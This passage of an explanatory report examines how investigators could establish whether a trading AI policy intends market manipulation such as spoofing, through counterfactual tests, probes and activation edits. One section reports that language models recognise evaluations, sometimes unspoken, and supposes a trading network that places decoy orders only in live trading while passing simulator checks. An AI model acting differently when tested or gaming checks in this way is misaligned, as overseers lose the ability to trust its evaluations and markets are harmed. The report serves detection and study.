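Small changes to the training levels altered what the policy learned. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of them greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues placed it anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, and the resulting policy went for coins wherever they were. A trading policy trained only in markets where displays always lower the price is like the first CoinRun policy, because the reward does not determine what it will do where displays have no effect.

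Ward and colleagues apply their behavioural definition to these results. The original policy kept running right even when the coin was directly in front of it, so they conclude that it did not intend to get the coin, or at least that the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. The policy trained with varied coin positions changed course, so by this definition it did intend to get the coin.

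Moving a coin closer does not guarantee that the policy will get it, because the policy still has to collect it. The move changes both what the policy sees and what it can gain, so a policy that reflexively approaches anything that looks like a coin would also pass this test.

### Telling a language model that the outcome is guaranteed

With a language model, an experimenter can guarantee an outcome by stating in the prompt that it will happen. Ward and colleagues tried this with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 recommended calling the emergency services and advised against self-treating. When the same message also mentioned that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user medical help.

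In another example they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". Asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already suggested a banana, but continued if the user had suggested an apple. The apple control shows that mentioning just any fruit was not enough to end the hints. When the instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 steered the user towards "monkey" first and moved on once they had said it. By the definition, it intended the user to say both words, "monkey" as a means and "banana" as the end.

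The definition gave the wrong result in the last example. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Because guaranteeing the user's knowledge changed GPT-4's behaviour, the definition implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives.

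Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, in which case it did not intend to teach anyone to make explosives. Or it may have understood the text all along, and the explicit mention made avoiding harm outweigh being helpful. In that case, they accept that the teaching may have been intentional.

As a control like the apple, the user could name C-4 but say that they do *not* know how to make it. If GPT-4 refused that request too, the name would explain the refusal and the guarantee would be irrelevant. A trading test needs the same precaution. If an investigator signals a guaranteed price fall through an extra input or an unusual price path, the policy may be reacting to how odd the signal is. The investigator should also make an equally conspicuous change that has no bearing on the suspected aim, and compare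 the two results.

### Scoring a policy in nearby scenarios

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, use a score instead of a yes-or-no test. For an event such as a collision, they calculate the highest and lowest probabilities that any reasonable policy could give it, Pmax and Pmin, and the probability under the agent's own policy, Pagent. Then

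agency = Pmax − Pmin, and intention quotient = (Pagent − Pmin) / (Pmax − Pmin)

The quotient is 1 for an agent that does everything possible to cause the event and 0 for one that does everything possible to avoid it. Agency measures how much the agent's choices could matter. The score for a sequence of moments is the average of their quotients, with more weight on moments with more agency.

In their case study, a simulated car hits a pedestrian on a slippery road where a parked truck blocks the view. The car's quotient was 0.73, but its agency was only 0.18, so almost any driver might have hit the pedestrian. They therefore generated nearby scenarios by varying how slippery the road was, how cautious the pedestrian was and whether the truck was there. With 20 of these added to the original, the quotient averaged 0.84 and agency 0.50, which met their thresholds of 0.75 and 0.5 for evidence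 of intention. The verdict was correct, because the car was programmed to reach the end of the street and to hit the pedestrian if it got the chance (Cano Córdoba 2025, *Towards Responsible AI*).

The same analysis gave a quotient of 0.86 for this hostile driver, 0.53 for a reckless one that ignored the pedestrian's position, and 0.14 for a cautious one. The result for the reckless driver was still inconclusive after 100 scenarios. The three drivers had been almost indistinguishable in the original collision.

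Prosecutors made a similar comparison between Coscia's cancellations and those of other high-frequency traders. But those traders had their own strategies and traded at other times, so their circumstances could explain some of the difference. The three simulated drivers, by contrast, faced identical conditions. An investigator could likewise test the suspect policy, a known honest market maker and a hand-written spoofing program in the same market situations, including ones that never arose in live trading.

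Experiments can also answer the objection that Flotron's lawyers raised about "cherry picked" trades, provided that the investigator chooses the range and number of scenarios in advance. The procedure used by Cano Córdoba and colleagues instead keeps adding scenarios until the scores reach a threshold or the number reaches a limit. Checking the scores repeatedly makes it more likely that a verdict will arise by chance. Cano Córdoba suggests setting the thresholds to suit criminal or civil standards of proof, but a quotient of 0.95 means that the policy is close to the most effective way of causing the event, not that there is a 95% probability of intention.

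That limits what the quotient can show about the 200-contract order. In the trading records used earlier to illustrate Bellot and colleagues' theorem, the price fell 90% of the time after a display and 10% of the time without one. If those are the only two choices, agency is 0.8 and any policy that displays the order has a quotient of 1, regardless of why it does so. Nearby scenarios could test explanation B, that the order is an ordinary quote, because a market maker has little reason to post an offer that has almost no chance of trading. They would not distinguish A, where the policy displays the order to lower the price, from C, where the display is a trained reflex, if the reflex occurred in the same scenarios.

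Cano Córdoba acknowledges a related problem with the example of a car that misreads 30 km/h signs as 80. The method would find evidence that the car speeds intentionally in slow zones, although it is trying to obey the limit. He replies that, for other road users, such a systematic fault is functionally equivalent to intentional speeding. This may be a good reason to take the car off the road, but an offence that requires intent depends on the difference between misreading the limit and intending to break it, which he sets aside.

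### Four tests for the 200-contract order

An investigator can design changes that affect A and B differently. As before, displaying the order saves 20 ticks and costs 3 under A, and earns 17 ticks from fills under B. The table gives each explanation's predictions for four changes, assuming that the policy is frozen, can detect the change, and, under C, still receives the patterns that trigger its displays.

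| Change | A: aimed at the price | B: ordinary quote | C: trained reflex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other traders ignore the large order | Stops, because displaying now loses 3 ticks | Continues | Continues |
| The price of the 10 contracts is fixed in advance | Stops, for the same reason | Continues | Continues |
| Orders cannot be cancelled for one second | Stops if the order's chance of trading rises above 10% | Mostly continues, perhaps with smaller orders | Continues |
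| Large orders are hidden from other traders | Stops, because a hidden order cannot mislead anyone | Continues, because hidden orders can still trade | Continues |

**Ignored orders.** To make other traders ignore the order, the investigator can replace those who react to the order book. *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) describes a simulator with "tactical" traders, who respond to order book imbalance, and noise traders. A 60-lot limit order moved the price much more when tactical traders were present. However, removing them does not eliminate price impact. In a market of noise traders alone, larger limit orders still had more impact than small ones, and the price recovered less after a market order. The investigator would have to measure this remaining impact.

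Fixing the price the policy pays removes the benefit of a lower market price but still lets the market price fall. The prediction for A is based on the assumption that the policy pursues a lower price only as a means to profit. Training can turn a means into something more like an end, as Langosco and colleagues found in a maze where a policy needed keys to open chests but was rewarded only for opening chests. They trained it with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. A trading policy that had learned to pursue low prices in this way would still be aimed at moving the market price, so it would keep displaying the order when its purchase price was fixed but stop when other traders ignored the order.

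**A ban on quick cancellation** provides more evidence about the intent to cancel than about the price. Requiring orders to stay open for at least one second would have affected more than 99% of Coscia's large orders, but only about 35% of those placed by other high-frequency traders. A longer ban would be less informative, because honest market makers also need to withdraw outdated quotes.

The investigator can make this test more revealing by letting the policy choose between displayed and hidden orders. The honest seller in the model by Barzykin and colleagues loses money when its own offers push the price down, so it would prefer to hide them unless hidden orders lost their place in the queue, whereas under A a hidden order has no use.

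The predictions of B and C are almost the same throughout the table, so a policy that passes all four tests could be an honest market maker or a spoofer by reflex. Retraining the policy under the first change would distinguish them, because the displays should then continue only if B is true.

| Result when other traders ignore the order | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy that knows about the change | Stops | Continues | Continues |
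| Policy after retraining | Stops | Continues | Stops |

### Give the policy a cue, or let it retrain

These predictions assume that the policy "knows about the change". A frozen policy whose inputs stay the same will behave as before, whatever its purpose. The investigator must therefore either give the policy a cue or let it learn from the new results, and these two methods reveal different things.

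Choosing a cue is difficult. Suppose the policy's inputs include the number of contracts it still has to buy. The investigator sets this to zero, so a lower price is worth nothing, and the displays stop. That fits A, but it also fits C if the number varied during training, because training would have reinforced displays only when there was something to buy. If the cue is instead an input the policy has never encountered, a policy that does plan its price moves may keep displaying because it may not have learned what the input means.

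One solution is to teach the policy what a cue means without rewarding or penalising the behaviour being tested. During training, a flag could mark periods in which other traders ignore the order book. The exchange would accept only small orders in those periods, so the policy would never learn from experience whether a large display is profitable while the flag is on. The investigator would then turn on the flag and allow large orders. Under A, the policy should hold back if it has learned from its small orders that prices no longer react. Under C, there is less reason for the reflex to weaken, because the policy has never displayed 200 contracts with the flag on and gone unrewarded.

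Holding back would be some of the best behavioural evidence for A, but it would not be conclusive, because the network might simply have learned to trade less when the flag was on. The investigator should check that the network continues its other quoting when the flag is on, and that it still makes large displays when a second, irrelevant flag is on instead.

A policy with memory can use the results of its own recent displays as a cue. If it stops making displays after the last few were not followed by a price fall, it may have updated an estimate of price impact. Or it may have learned in training that displays are rarely profitable after several failures, without estimating why.

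Retraining needs no cue, but it tests whether the reward still supports the behaviour, not why the original policy acted. The closest example in trading is *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (Mizuta, 2020), which used a genetic algorithm. Such an algorithm generates many candidate strategies, keeps the most profitable, and recombines and mutates them. Each candidate was a list of 800 actions, each of which was to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. A simulated market with 900 other traders scored 10,000 candidates in each of 1,500 generations.

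When the candidate strategies' trades could move the price, the winning strategy bought heavily early on and pushed the price up. Trend-following traders then drove it higher, and the strategy sold to them. Mizuta also ran the algorithm on a fixed price path, as in a backtest, where a firm tests a strategy on past prices that cannot react to its trades. In this setting, the winning strategy tended to buy while the price was below the stock's fundamental value, and the manipulation did not appear.

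The comparison is good evidence that the buying and selling pattern was selected for its effect on the price, although Mizuta ran the whole experiment only once. It is not evidence of purpose, because a fixed list of 800 actions takes no observations and makes no predictions, so nothing in it could represent the price or anyone's reaction to it. The list is a pure case of explanation C, and the retraining test correctly detects a selected effect.

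Turning off price impact completely also makes the market look different to the policy. The model in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* allows a subtler change, which is to leave the impact in place but make it unprofitable. If the lasting effect of a trade grew in proportion to its size (δ = 1 instead of 0.1), the paper's cash-flow formula would give any sequence of trades that starts and ends with no inventory an expected profit of

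(θ/2 − κ) · Σvₜ² = −0.00025 · Σvₜ²

where vₜ is the quantity traded in period t. This is always a loss, so a policy that had been trading for the sake of its price impact should learn to stop. The test would work only with an accurate reward. Because the reward in that study favoured buying at any positive price, the policy might have kept buying after retraining for a reason unrelated to impact.

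### Unfamiliar inputs and imperfect simulators

A policy may also stop working when a change is new to it. Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralisation from this kind of capability failure, in which the policy no longer does anything sensible. To tell them apart in a small grid world, they compared how well a policy's path fitted two hypotheses, that it came from an agent seeking some goal or from a fixed rule with no goal. The goal-seeking hypothesis had a probability of 0.9999 for a policy that went efficiently to the place where its goal had been in training, and 0.07 for one that had memorised a single route and got lost when its starting point changed.

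That calculation is impractical for a large network in a realistic market, but a simpler check is to look at the rest of the policy's behaviour. If the large displays stop while the policy still buys its 10 contracts at reasonable prices and manages its inventory as usual, the change has probably removed a reason for displaying. If everything else deteriorates as well, the result is weak evidence about purpose.

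The simulator itself may be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* points out that simulations based on historical data usually ignore price impact. In such a replay, other traders do not react to the large order, and the policy has not been given this information. If the policy keeps displaying large orders in a replay, that is therefore not evidence against A, and if the displays earn no profit there, that does not show they would be harmless in a live market.

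A simulator with reactive traders avoids this problem, but its results depend on how those traders behave. Before changing anything, an investigator should check that the policy's display rate, fill rate and cancellation times in the simulator match its live records. Repeating the tests with different kinds of simulated traders would show whether the result depends on one set of assumptions.

### Policies that can tell when they are being tested

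Language models can often recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in all six models it studied, a probe could separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the model's internal activations. The probe's AUROC was above 0.7 at the best layer, which means it had more than a 70% chance of ranking a random test prompt above a random ordinary one. Guessing would score 0.5. This result does not show that the models used the distinction, and the probe may have picked up other differences between the two sets of prompts.

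There is evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. A model may also recognise a test without saying so. According to the same paper, the UK AI Security Institute found that, when asked afterwards, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. However, the rate at which the model raised the possibility unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3% between the two versions. An investigator who only searched the models' output for remarks about being tested would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

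Whether a policy can recognise a test matters most for language models that trade. Nandi and colleagues' sessions with two Claude models produced no spoofing alerts, but a model that recognised the simulation might have traded differently on a real exchange. A small network trained only on market data has no general concept of a test, but it can learn to respond to differences between a simulator and an exchange, such as unusually regular gaps between messages. If a firm trained the network in both and penalised suspicious orders only in the simulator, the network could keep placing large displayed orders only in live trading.

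Such a policy could pass a counterfactual test because it would display few large orders both before and after the change. Comparing its behaviour in the unchanged simulation with its behaviour in live trading could expose it. If the policy displays the large order at 30% of thin-book moments on the exchange but at only 2% when the simulator reproduces those moments, the investigator needs to explain the gap before drawing any conclusion from the four tests.

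## What can be read from a network's internal states

Behavioural tests may not show whether a policy predicts how its own orders will affect the price. If it does, the network should contain that prediction just before it places the 200-contract order. Investigators can look for the prediction by training a probe on the network's activations.

### Training a probe

To build a probe for the expected fall in price, the investigator freezes the policy and runs it through thousands of market situations. In each one, the investigator records the activations of one layer at one moment, and notes how far the order really lowers the price. The simplest probe is linear:

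ŷ = w · h + b

where h is the list of activations, ŷ is the predicted fall, w gives each activation a weight, and b is a constant. The investigator chooses w and b to make the errors small on most of the situations and tests the probe on the rest. This training changes the probe and leaves the policy as it was. A common score is R², the share of the variation in the true values that the probe predicts. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than always guessing the average scores 0.

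A linear probe's score is informative only on situations the probe has not seen. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of a State-Space Foundation Model*, Mohl, Bismuth and colleagues (2026) had 65,536 activations per layer and only 2,014 examples. With so few examples relative to activations, a linear probe can fit almost any set of labels, including random ones, so they tested each probe on trading days it had not seen.

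One network learned to predict the next message (an order, a cancellation or a trade) for eight large US stocks. Although it never received the order book itself, a probe could recover the order flow imbalance of the previous 500 messages from its internal states with an R² of 0.59.

### What the score has to beat

A probe's high score can come from the data or from the probe itself, so investigators need comparisons, such as an untrained copy of the network with random weights or a prediction made from simple market data without the network. Acero (2026) made both comparisons in *What Do Foundation Models for Market Microstructure Learn?* for networks trained on simulated markets, where the true settings were known.

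| Quantity (study) | Trained network | Untrained network | Simple market data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order flow imbalance, last 500 messages (Mohl and colleagues) | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Current spread (Mohl and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Quantity waiting in the book (Mohl and colleagues) | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| Price move over the next 25 messages (Mohl and colleagues) | 0.04 | 0 or less | 0.04 |
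| Share of trend-following traders (Acero) | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Typical distance of orders from the best price (Acero) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.87 |

The last row has the highest score for a trained network but is the least informative, because the untrained network scored just as well. Acero concludes that decoding a quantity from a network is not, on its own, evidence that the network learned it.

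Another control replaces the true labels with random ones. *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (2023) describes a version that gives each word one of 17 arbitrary labels in place of its part of speech. If the probe learns these almost as well as the real labels, it is memorising. The gap between the two accuracies is called the probe's selectivity.

These comparisons matter because a network computes its activations from its inputs and its memory of earlier inputs, so the activations cannot contain information absent from these sources. As *Excess Separability* (2026) notes, a powerful enough probe can recover any property that the inputs determine. But an investigator can show that a small probe does better with the activations than with the raw inputs, which means the network has already done part of the calculation.

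A low probe score is weak evidence that the information is absent from the network. In the network Mohl and colleagues studied, order flow was readable in the third of 13 layers, almost unreadable in the middle layers and faintly readable near the end. An investigator who had probed only the middle layers would have missed it.

### Information that a network does not use

Even a probe that passes every control shows only that information is present, not that the network relies on it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested for this reliance by comparing language networks trained on ordinary data with others trained on control data, in which a linguistic feature such as tense did not help with the task. Probes recovered the feature about equally well from both.

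A probe of a trading policy could give a misleading result in the same way. Suppose a trained reflex (explanation C) makes the policy display the large order whenever the book is thin. The network must then register how thin the book is. Because displayed orders move prices further in thin books, a probe for the expected fall would score well by reading thinness, even though the network does not estimate the fall. To avoid this, the investigator needs situations where the books are equally thin but other traders react differently, and where the policy could observe the difference beforehand.

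### A language model in a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, by Arghal, Chen and colleagues, combines behavioural tests with probes. GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model with downloadable weights, had to reach a goal on a square grid one step at a time, with the whole grid shown as text in the prompt. The model chose a move on a shortest path 97.3% of the time on 7×7 grids and 78.7% on 15×15 grids. Rotating or reflecting the grids made no detectable difference.

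In one version, a locked door blocked the route, and the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its moves off the shortest path went towards the key. In another test, the model had two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key, and it collected the key in 67.3% of runs.

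Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, because it explained how to use keys and doors even when the grid had no door. Behaviour alone does not show whether the model was pursuing the key, following an association or misreading the grid.

To find out what information about the grid the model's activations contained, they trained probes on the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason in text. Given the activations and a square's coordinates, each probe predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. On 11×11 grids, a probe with a hidden layer of 1,024 units classified 75.7% of squares correctly, and a linear probe classified 39.1% correctly. The decoded maps were blurred, often marking several neighbouring squares as the goal, but the best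 guess for the goal was on average less than two steps from its true position.

The researchers infer from the gap between the probes that the model encodes its map non-linearly. But the linear probe received the coordinates as two extra inputs, so it could only assign each type of square to one unbroken block of the grid. It could not have reproduced scattered walls, regardless of how the model encoded them.

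The researchers then checked whether the model's moves were optimal on the decoded maps. On average, 82.5% were, including 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid. Some moves that seemed to show the model failing to pursue its goal may therefore have been errors about the layout. But more of the moves, about 87%, were optimal on the real grid given in the prompt, so the decoded maps were a worse guide to the model's behaviour.

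Another probe tried to read the next ten moves all at once. Its accuracy, and that of the map probe, changed after the model had reasoned:

| What the probe had to predict | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of each square | 75% | 60% |
| The next move | 41.5% | 66.5% |
| Distance to the goal (average error) | 3.2 steps | 2.7 steps |

Longer plans were easier to read before the network reasoned. At that point, the probe got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, against about 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a lenient baseline, because anyone who can see the grid can rule out many moves. A stricter baseline would be the same probe trained on the grid itself.

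The shift suggests that a model can form a broad picture of its situation and then keep mainly what it needs for the next action. If a trading network works similarly, a price forecast could influence its decision to display an order but be hard to read by the time the order goes out. Investigators should therefore probe the network at several points in its calculation.

The researchers also replaced activations with those from a grid in which the agent or the goal had moved. Replacing them at a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, so the model's choice did not depend only on the layer from which the map could be read. Replacing them at all layers together always changed the move, but doing so across the whole text of the grid is close to showing the model a different grid.

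### One goal, many networks

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that researchers can find goals inside networks. They argue that goals are multiply realisable, meaning that two systems can pursue the same goal with entirely different internal states. A goal may also lie partly outside the system. A mouse that has learned to search for something yellow may be searching for cheese without representing cheese. Similarly, a trading policy might represent only that the queues have become lopsided, even though it profits from the fall in price that follows.

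In one experiment, researchers trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into groups. They then trained linear and non-linear classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Both kinds performed at chance once there were enough networks for a reliable test.

The experiment is weak evidence about goals. The classifier had to recognise a task rather than an aim, because sorting points does not involve choosing actions to bring about an outcome. The classifier also read raw weights, which can differ greatly between networks that do the same thing. If a network has a hidden layer of eight units, reordering those units gives 8! = 40,320 different lists of weights for the same function. A thousand examples may be too few for a classifier to learn to ignore such differences.

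This result suggests that a probe built for one network may be useless on another, including a retrained version of the same policy. It does not imply that most probes will fail, because most read activations within one network, where the units stay in the same order.

A probe learns to read a quantity from a network's activations by comparing situations in which that quantity differs. If a policy always pursues profit, a probe can learn to read its changing forecasts and plans, but not the constant aim behind them, because there are no situations in which the policy pursues something else.

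### From predicting a lower price to wanting one

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, explains why finding the idea of a lower price in a network would not be enough to establish the network's goal. A concept such as "price" has to form part of a proposition, such as "the price will fall", and the system has to take some attitude to that proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true or supposing it. An AI system that believes an earthquake has happened is very different from one that has an earthquake as its goal, although both represent the same event. Chalmers uses "goal" broadly enough to cover a thermostat's target temperature, so the distinction does not depend on whether networks have minds.

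Probes are better suited to beliefs than to goals. To train a probe for a belief-like state, researchers label each situation with a fact about the world, such as how far the price fell. To train one for goals, they would need to know the system's goals already. They could train the probe on several policies with different known aims, but it might not transfer to the policy under investigation. They could instead use one policy that is instructed sometimes to buy and sometimes to sell, and so benefits from lower prices in some cases and higher prices in others. But the probe could then succeed just by detecting the instruction in the policy's input.

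Chalmers also distinguishes active attitudes, which a network would hold in its activations, from standing ones, which would be in its weights. On this view, a forecast that the order will lower the price by two ticks would be in the activations, while a lasting preference for lower prices would be in the weights, as part of how the network turns forecasts into actions. It was therefore sensible for Rajcic and Søgaard to look for standing aims in the weights, but their method could not read them.

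The evidence for wanting must then come from how the network uses the forecast. Chalmers gives a traditional principle that, roughly, a system wants an outcome if it acts in ways that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true. For the 200-contract order, this principle leads to a test that combines a probe with behaviour. Displaying the order costs 3 ticks on average in unwanted trades, so a planner with 10 contracts to buy should display it whenever the forecast fall exceeds 0.3 ticks, and more reliably as the forecast fall grows. An honest seller with the same forecast loses money when the price falls, so it should display less as the forecast fall grows.

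The two policies could have equally accurate forecasts, and a probe would score the same on both. They differ in whether the display becomes more or less likely as the forecast fall gets larger. This is still a correlation, and thin books could produce both the forecast and the display, so the investigator should compare moments when the book is equally thin.

### Networks that manipulate, drive and plan

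The closest study of a learned manipulator's internal states is Zhou, Chen and Wei's *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (2026). They trained a small network with memory to trade among 20,000 simulated retail traders who follow recent prices. The network learned to buy, push the price up by buying and selling at the same time, sell its holding and wait. It repeated this cycle 8 to 11 times over 2,000 simulated days.

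Zhou and colleagues recorded the eight numbers in the network's memory each day and found that they formed a separate cluster for each of the four phases. They take this as confirmation that the network had internalised the phases as distinct states. But they plotted only one run, trained no probe, and did not compare the clusters with what the inputs alone would produce. The clusters may just reflect the network's holding and the price, because a network without memory learned the same cycle from little more than those two inputs.

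Even if the memory tracks the phases, it may not represent the aim. Rajcic and Søgaard cite research on mice in which brain cells tracked progress through a task without representing a particular goal. A network could similarly encode that selling is half finished without encoding any estimate of how its trades affect the price.

Driving is a better model for a spoofing probe because a driver has to predict what others will do and plan its own path. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the internal states of driving policies to predict where other vehicles, and the policy's own car, would be one to four seconds later. For each policy, they compared the results with those of probes trained on the raw inputs.

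The driving policies' internal states carried more information about other vehicles' future positions than simple probes could extract from the inputs. Before simulated collisions, however, the signal for the nearby vehicle became clearly concentrated only in the last second. One of the policies, trained by reinforcement learning, covered 99% of the distance to its goals on average, so good overall performance did not guarantee timely predictions. A profitable trading policy might likewise forecast other traders' reactions poorly or not at all.

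Jeon and colleagues also altered the representation of another vehicle. In the reinforcement-learning policy, the decoded plan for its own car changed in 37 of 58 cases. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise uses probes to look for plans in a network trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have probed a trading policy for a planned cancellation or an expected price response when it places an order. Mohl and colleagues studied networks that predict market messages and place no orders for profit, as did Acero. Zhou and colleagues trained a manipulator that traded once a day and had no orders to cancel. Nandi and colleagues review work on learned spoofing, but that work concerns behaviour, detection and controls.

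### Reading an order as the policy places it

US courts assess a trader's intent at the time the order was placed, so a useful probe would read the network at that moment. It would have to detect whether the network already encodes a plan to cancel the order and whether it encodes a prediction that the order will move the price.

A better way to label orders for planned cancellation is to restart the simulator many times from the moment of placement, with different market events each time, and measure how often the policy cancels just as the order is about to trade. A spoofer should cancel then, whereas an honest market maker should usually let the trade happen and cancel when the quote is out of date. Labelling each order by whether the policy later cancelled it would not work, because if large orders traded as rarely as Coscia's did in Chicago, a probe that always output "cancelled" would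 be right 99.92% of the time.

For the price response, the investigator can run each situation with and without the large order and use the average difference in price as the label. If the label were the later price, the probe might learn to forecast the market in general. The investigator also has to separate the expected fall from the expected profit. A two-tick fall on 10 contracts and a four-tick fall on five contracts both save 20 ticks. A probe that reads the expected fall should give different outputs in these two cases, while one that reads only the expected profit from displaying the order should give the same output.

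These labels record what the market does, but intent depends on what the policy expects the market to do. An investigator can separate the two by making other traders stop reacting without giving the policy any sign of the change. If the policy relies on a forecast, that forecast should then be wrong, and the probe should still indicate an expected fall.

A second probe of the same size should receive everything the policy observes, including its holding and recent messages, but not its activations. If it predicts cancellations as well as the first probe, the first may only be detecting the market conditions in which the policy tends to cancel. Policies without memory need particular care because they cannot store a plan between steps. If a policy has memory, the investigator can look for two histories that lead to the same order book and holding, then check whether a difference in the decoded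 plan predicts which order the policy will cancel.

**Lawful conditional orders.** Many honest orders also come with a plan to cancel, so the test set has to include them.

| Order | Plan to cancel at placement | Expected effect on the price | Is a trade welcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy | Before it can trade | A useful fall | No |
| Market maker's offer | If the price moves away | Little or none | Yes |
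| Paired orders | If the other order trades | None needed | Yes |
| Fill-or-kill order | If it cannot trade in full at once | None needed | Yes |
| Large honest sale | None | An unwelcome fall | Yes |

If the probe flags paired orders as often as decoys, it has learned to detect conditional cancellation rather than an intent to avoid trading. The policy would have to place these lawful paired orders itself, because a probe that works on a different network might not work on this one. Developers could make the test possible by including paired orders in the policy's training from the start.

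A positive reading from a probe is also weaker evidence when most orders are honest. Suppose only 1% of a policy's large orders are decoys. A probe that detects 95% of decoys and wrongly flags 5% of honest orders would flag about 590 of every 10,000 large orders, and only 95 of those, or 16%, would be decoys.

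## What happens when internal states are removed or altered

When a probe reads a price forecast from a policy's activations, investigators test whether the forecast affects the policy's orders by changing the activations that carry it and checking whether the orders change.

### Ablation, patching and steering as experiments

Ablation overwrites an activation with a value that carries no information about the current situation. The simplest choice is zero, but zero has no special meaning inside a network, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the activation's average value slightly more principled.

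Activation patching takes three runs. In the example in *PatchLens* (2026), a language model first completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the researcher saves its activations. In the second run, the model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In the third, the researcher repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces one activation with its saved value from the first run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

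Patching activations from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not tests whether they are sufficient to restore it, while patching in the other direction tests whether the original activations were necessary. Suppose a policy displays its 200-contract order only if it registers a thin book and also forecasts a price fall. Restoring either one alone does not produce the display, but corrupting either one stops it. If either were enough by itself, restoring one would produce the display, and corrupting only one would not stop it. An investigator who patches in only one direction can therefore miss part of the mechanism.

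Steering follows a simple formula:

h′ = h + α · v

where h is the list of activations, v is the added direction and α sets its strength. Researchers can take v from a probe's weights or from the average difference between two kinds of situation.

A change in behaviour after an activation is edited supports a claim about that activation only if comparable edits elsewhere have less effect. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) compares its edits with no edit, random edits and edits aimed at the wrong target. For a trading policy, the wrong target might be the network's estimate of the spread.

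*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that when agents interact with others, an altered action changes the history on which later decisions depend, so researchers also have to regenerate the rest of the play after an edit. For example, a policy that doesn't display an order at one point after an ablation might display it a second later.

### A maze with cheese in it

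Early work on goals inside a trained policy used a maze-solving network from Langosco and colleagues' study of goal misgeneralisation. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. When researchers placed it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) used three distances in the maze to predict where the network would go. Their predictions were 82.4% accurate, while always guessing the cheese would have been 71.4% accurate.

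About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, called channels, that roughly map onto the maze. In 11 of them, high values marked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced the values in these 11 channels with values from other mazes. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the network's preferred move at the fork between cheese and corner changed in 40% of 200 mazes. As a control, they also used values from mazes with the cheese in the same place, which disturbed the channels without changing the position they marked. The move then changed in 11% of mazes.

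Mini and colleagues then set a single one of the 32,768 activations at that point in the network to a high value, and the policy often walked to the corresponding part of the maze. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese.

They also computed a steering direction by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this direction made the policy much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Subtracting it often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so the edit seems to have changed whether the network detected any cheese, not how strongly it pursued cheese it had detected. Similarly, an edit that stopped a trading policy's large orders might do so only by hiding the order book from the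 policy.

### Plans inside Sokoban networks

In the puzzle Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto target squares but cannot pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Two studies from 2025 examined Sokoban-playing networks of the same design, which have a memory and run several rounds of computation before each move. Both networks learned by model-free reinforcement learning, which Ashton says may leave an agent without explicit predictions of what its actions will do.

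In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues used probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. In their test levels, the agent normally took a short route over a long one. To steer it onto the long route, they added the probes' weight vector for "never" to its activations at squares on the short route, and the vector for a direction of travel at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates over 200 levels of each type, with random vectors of similar size as the control.

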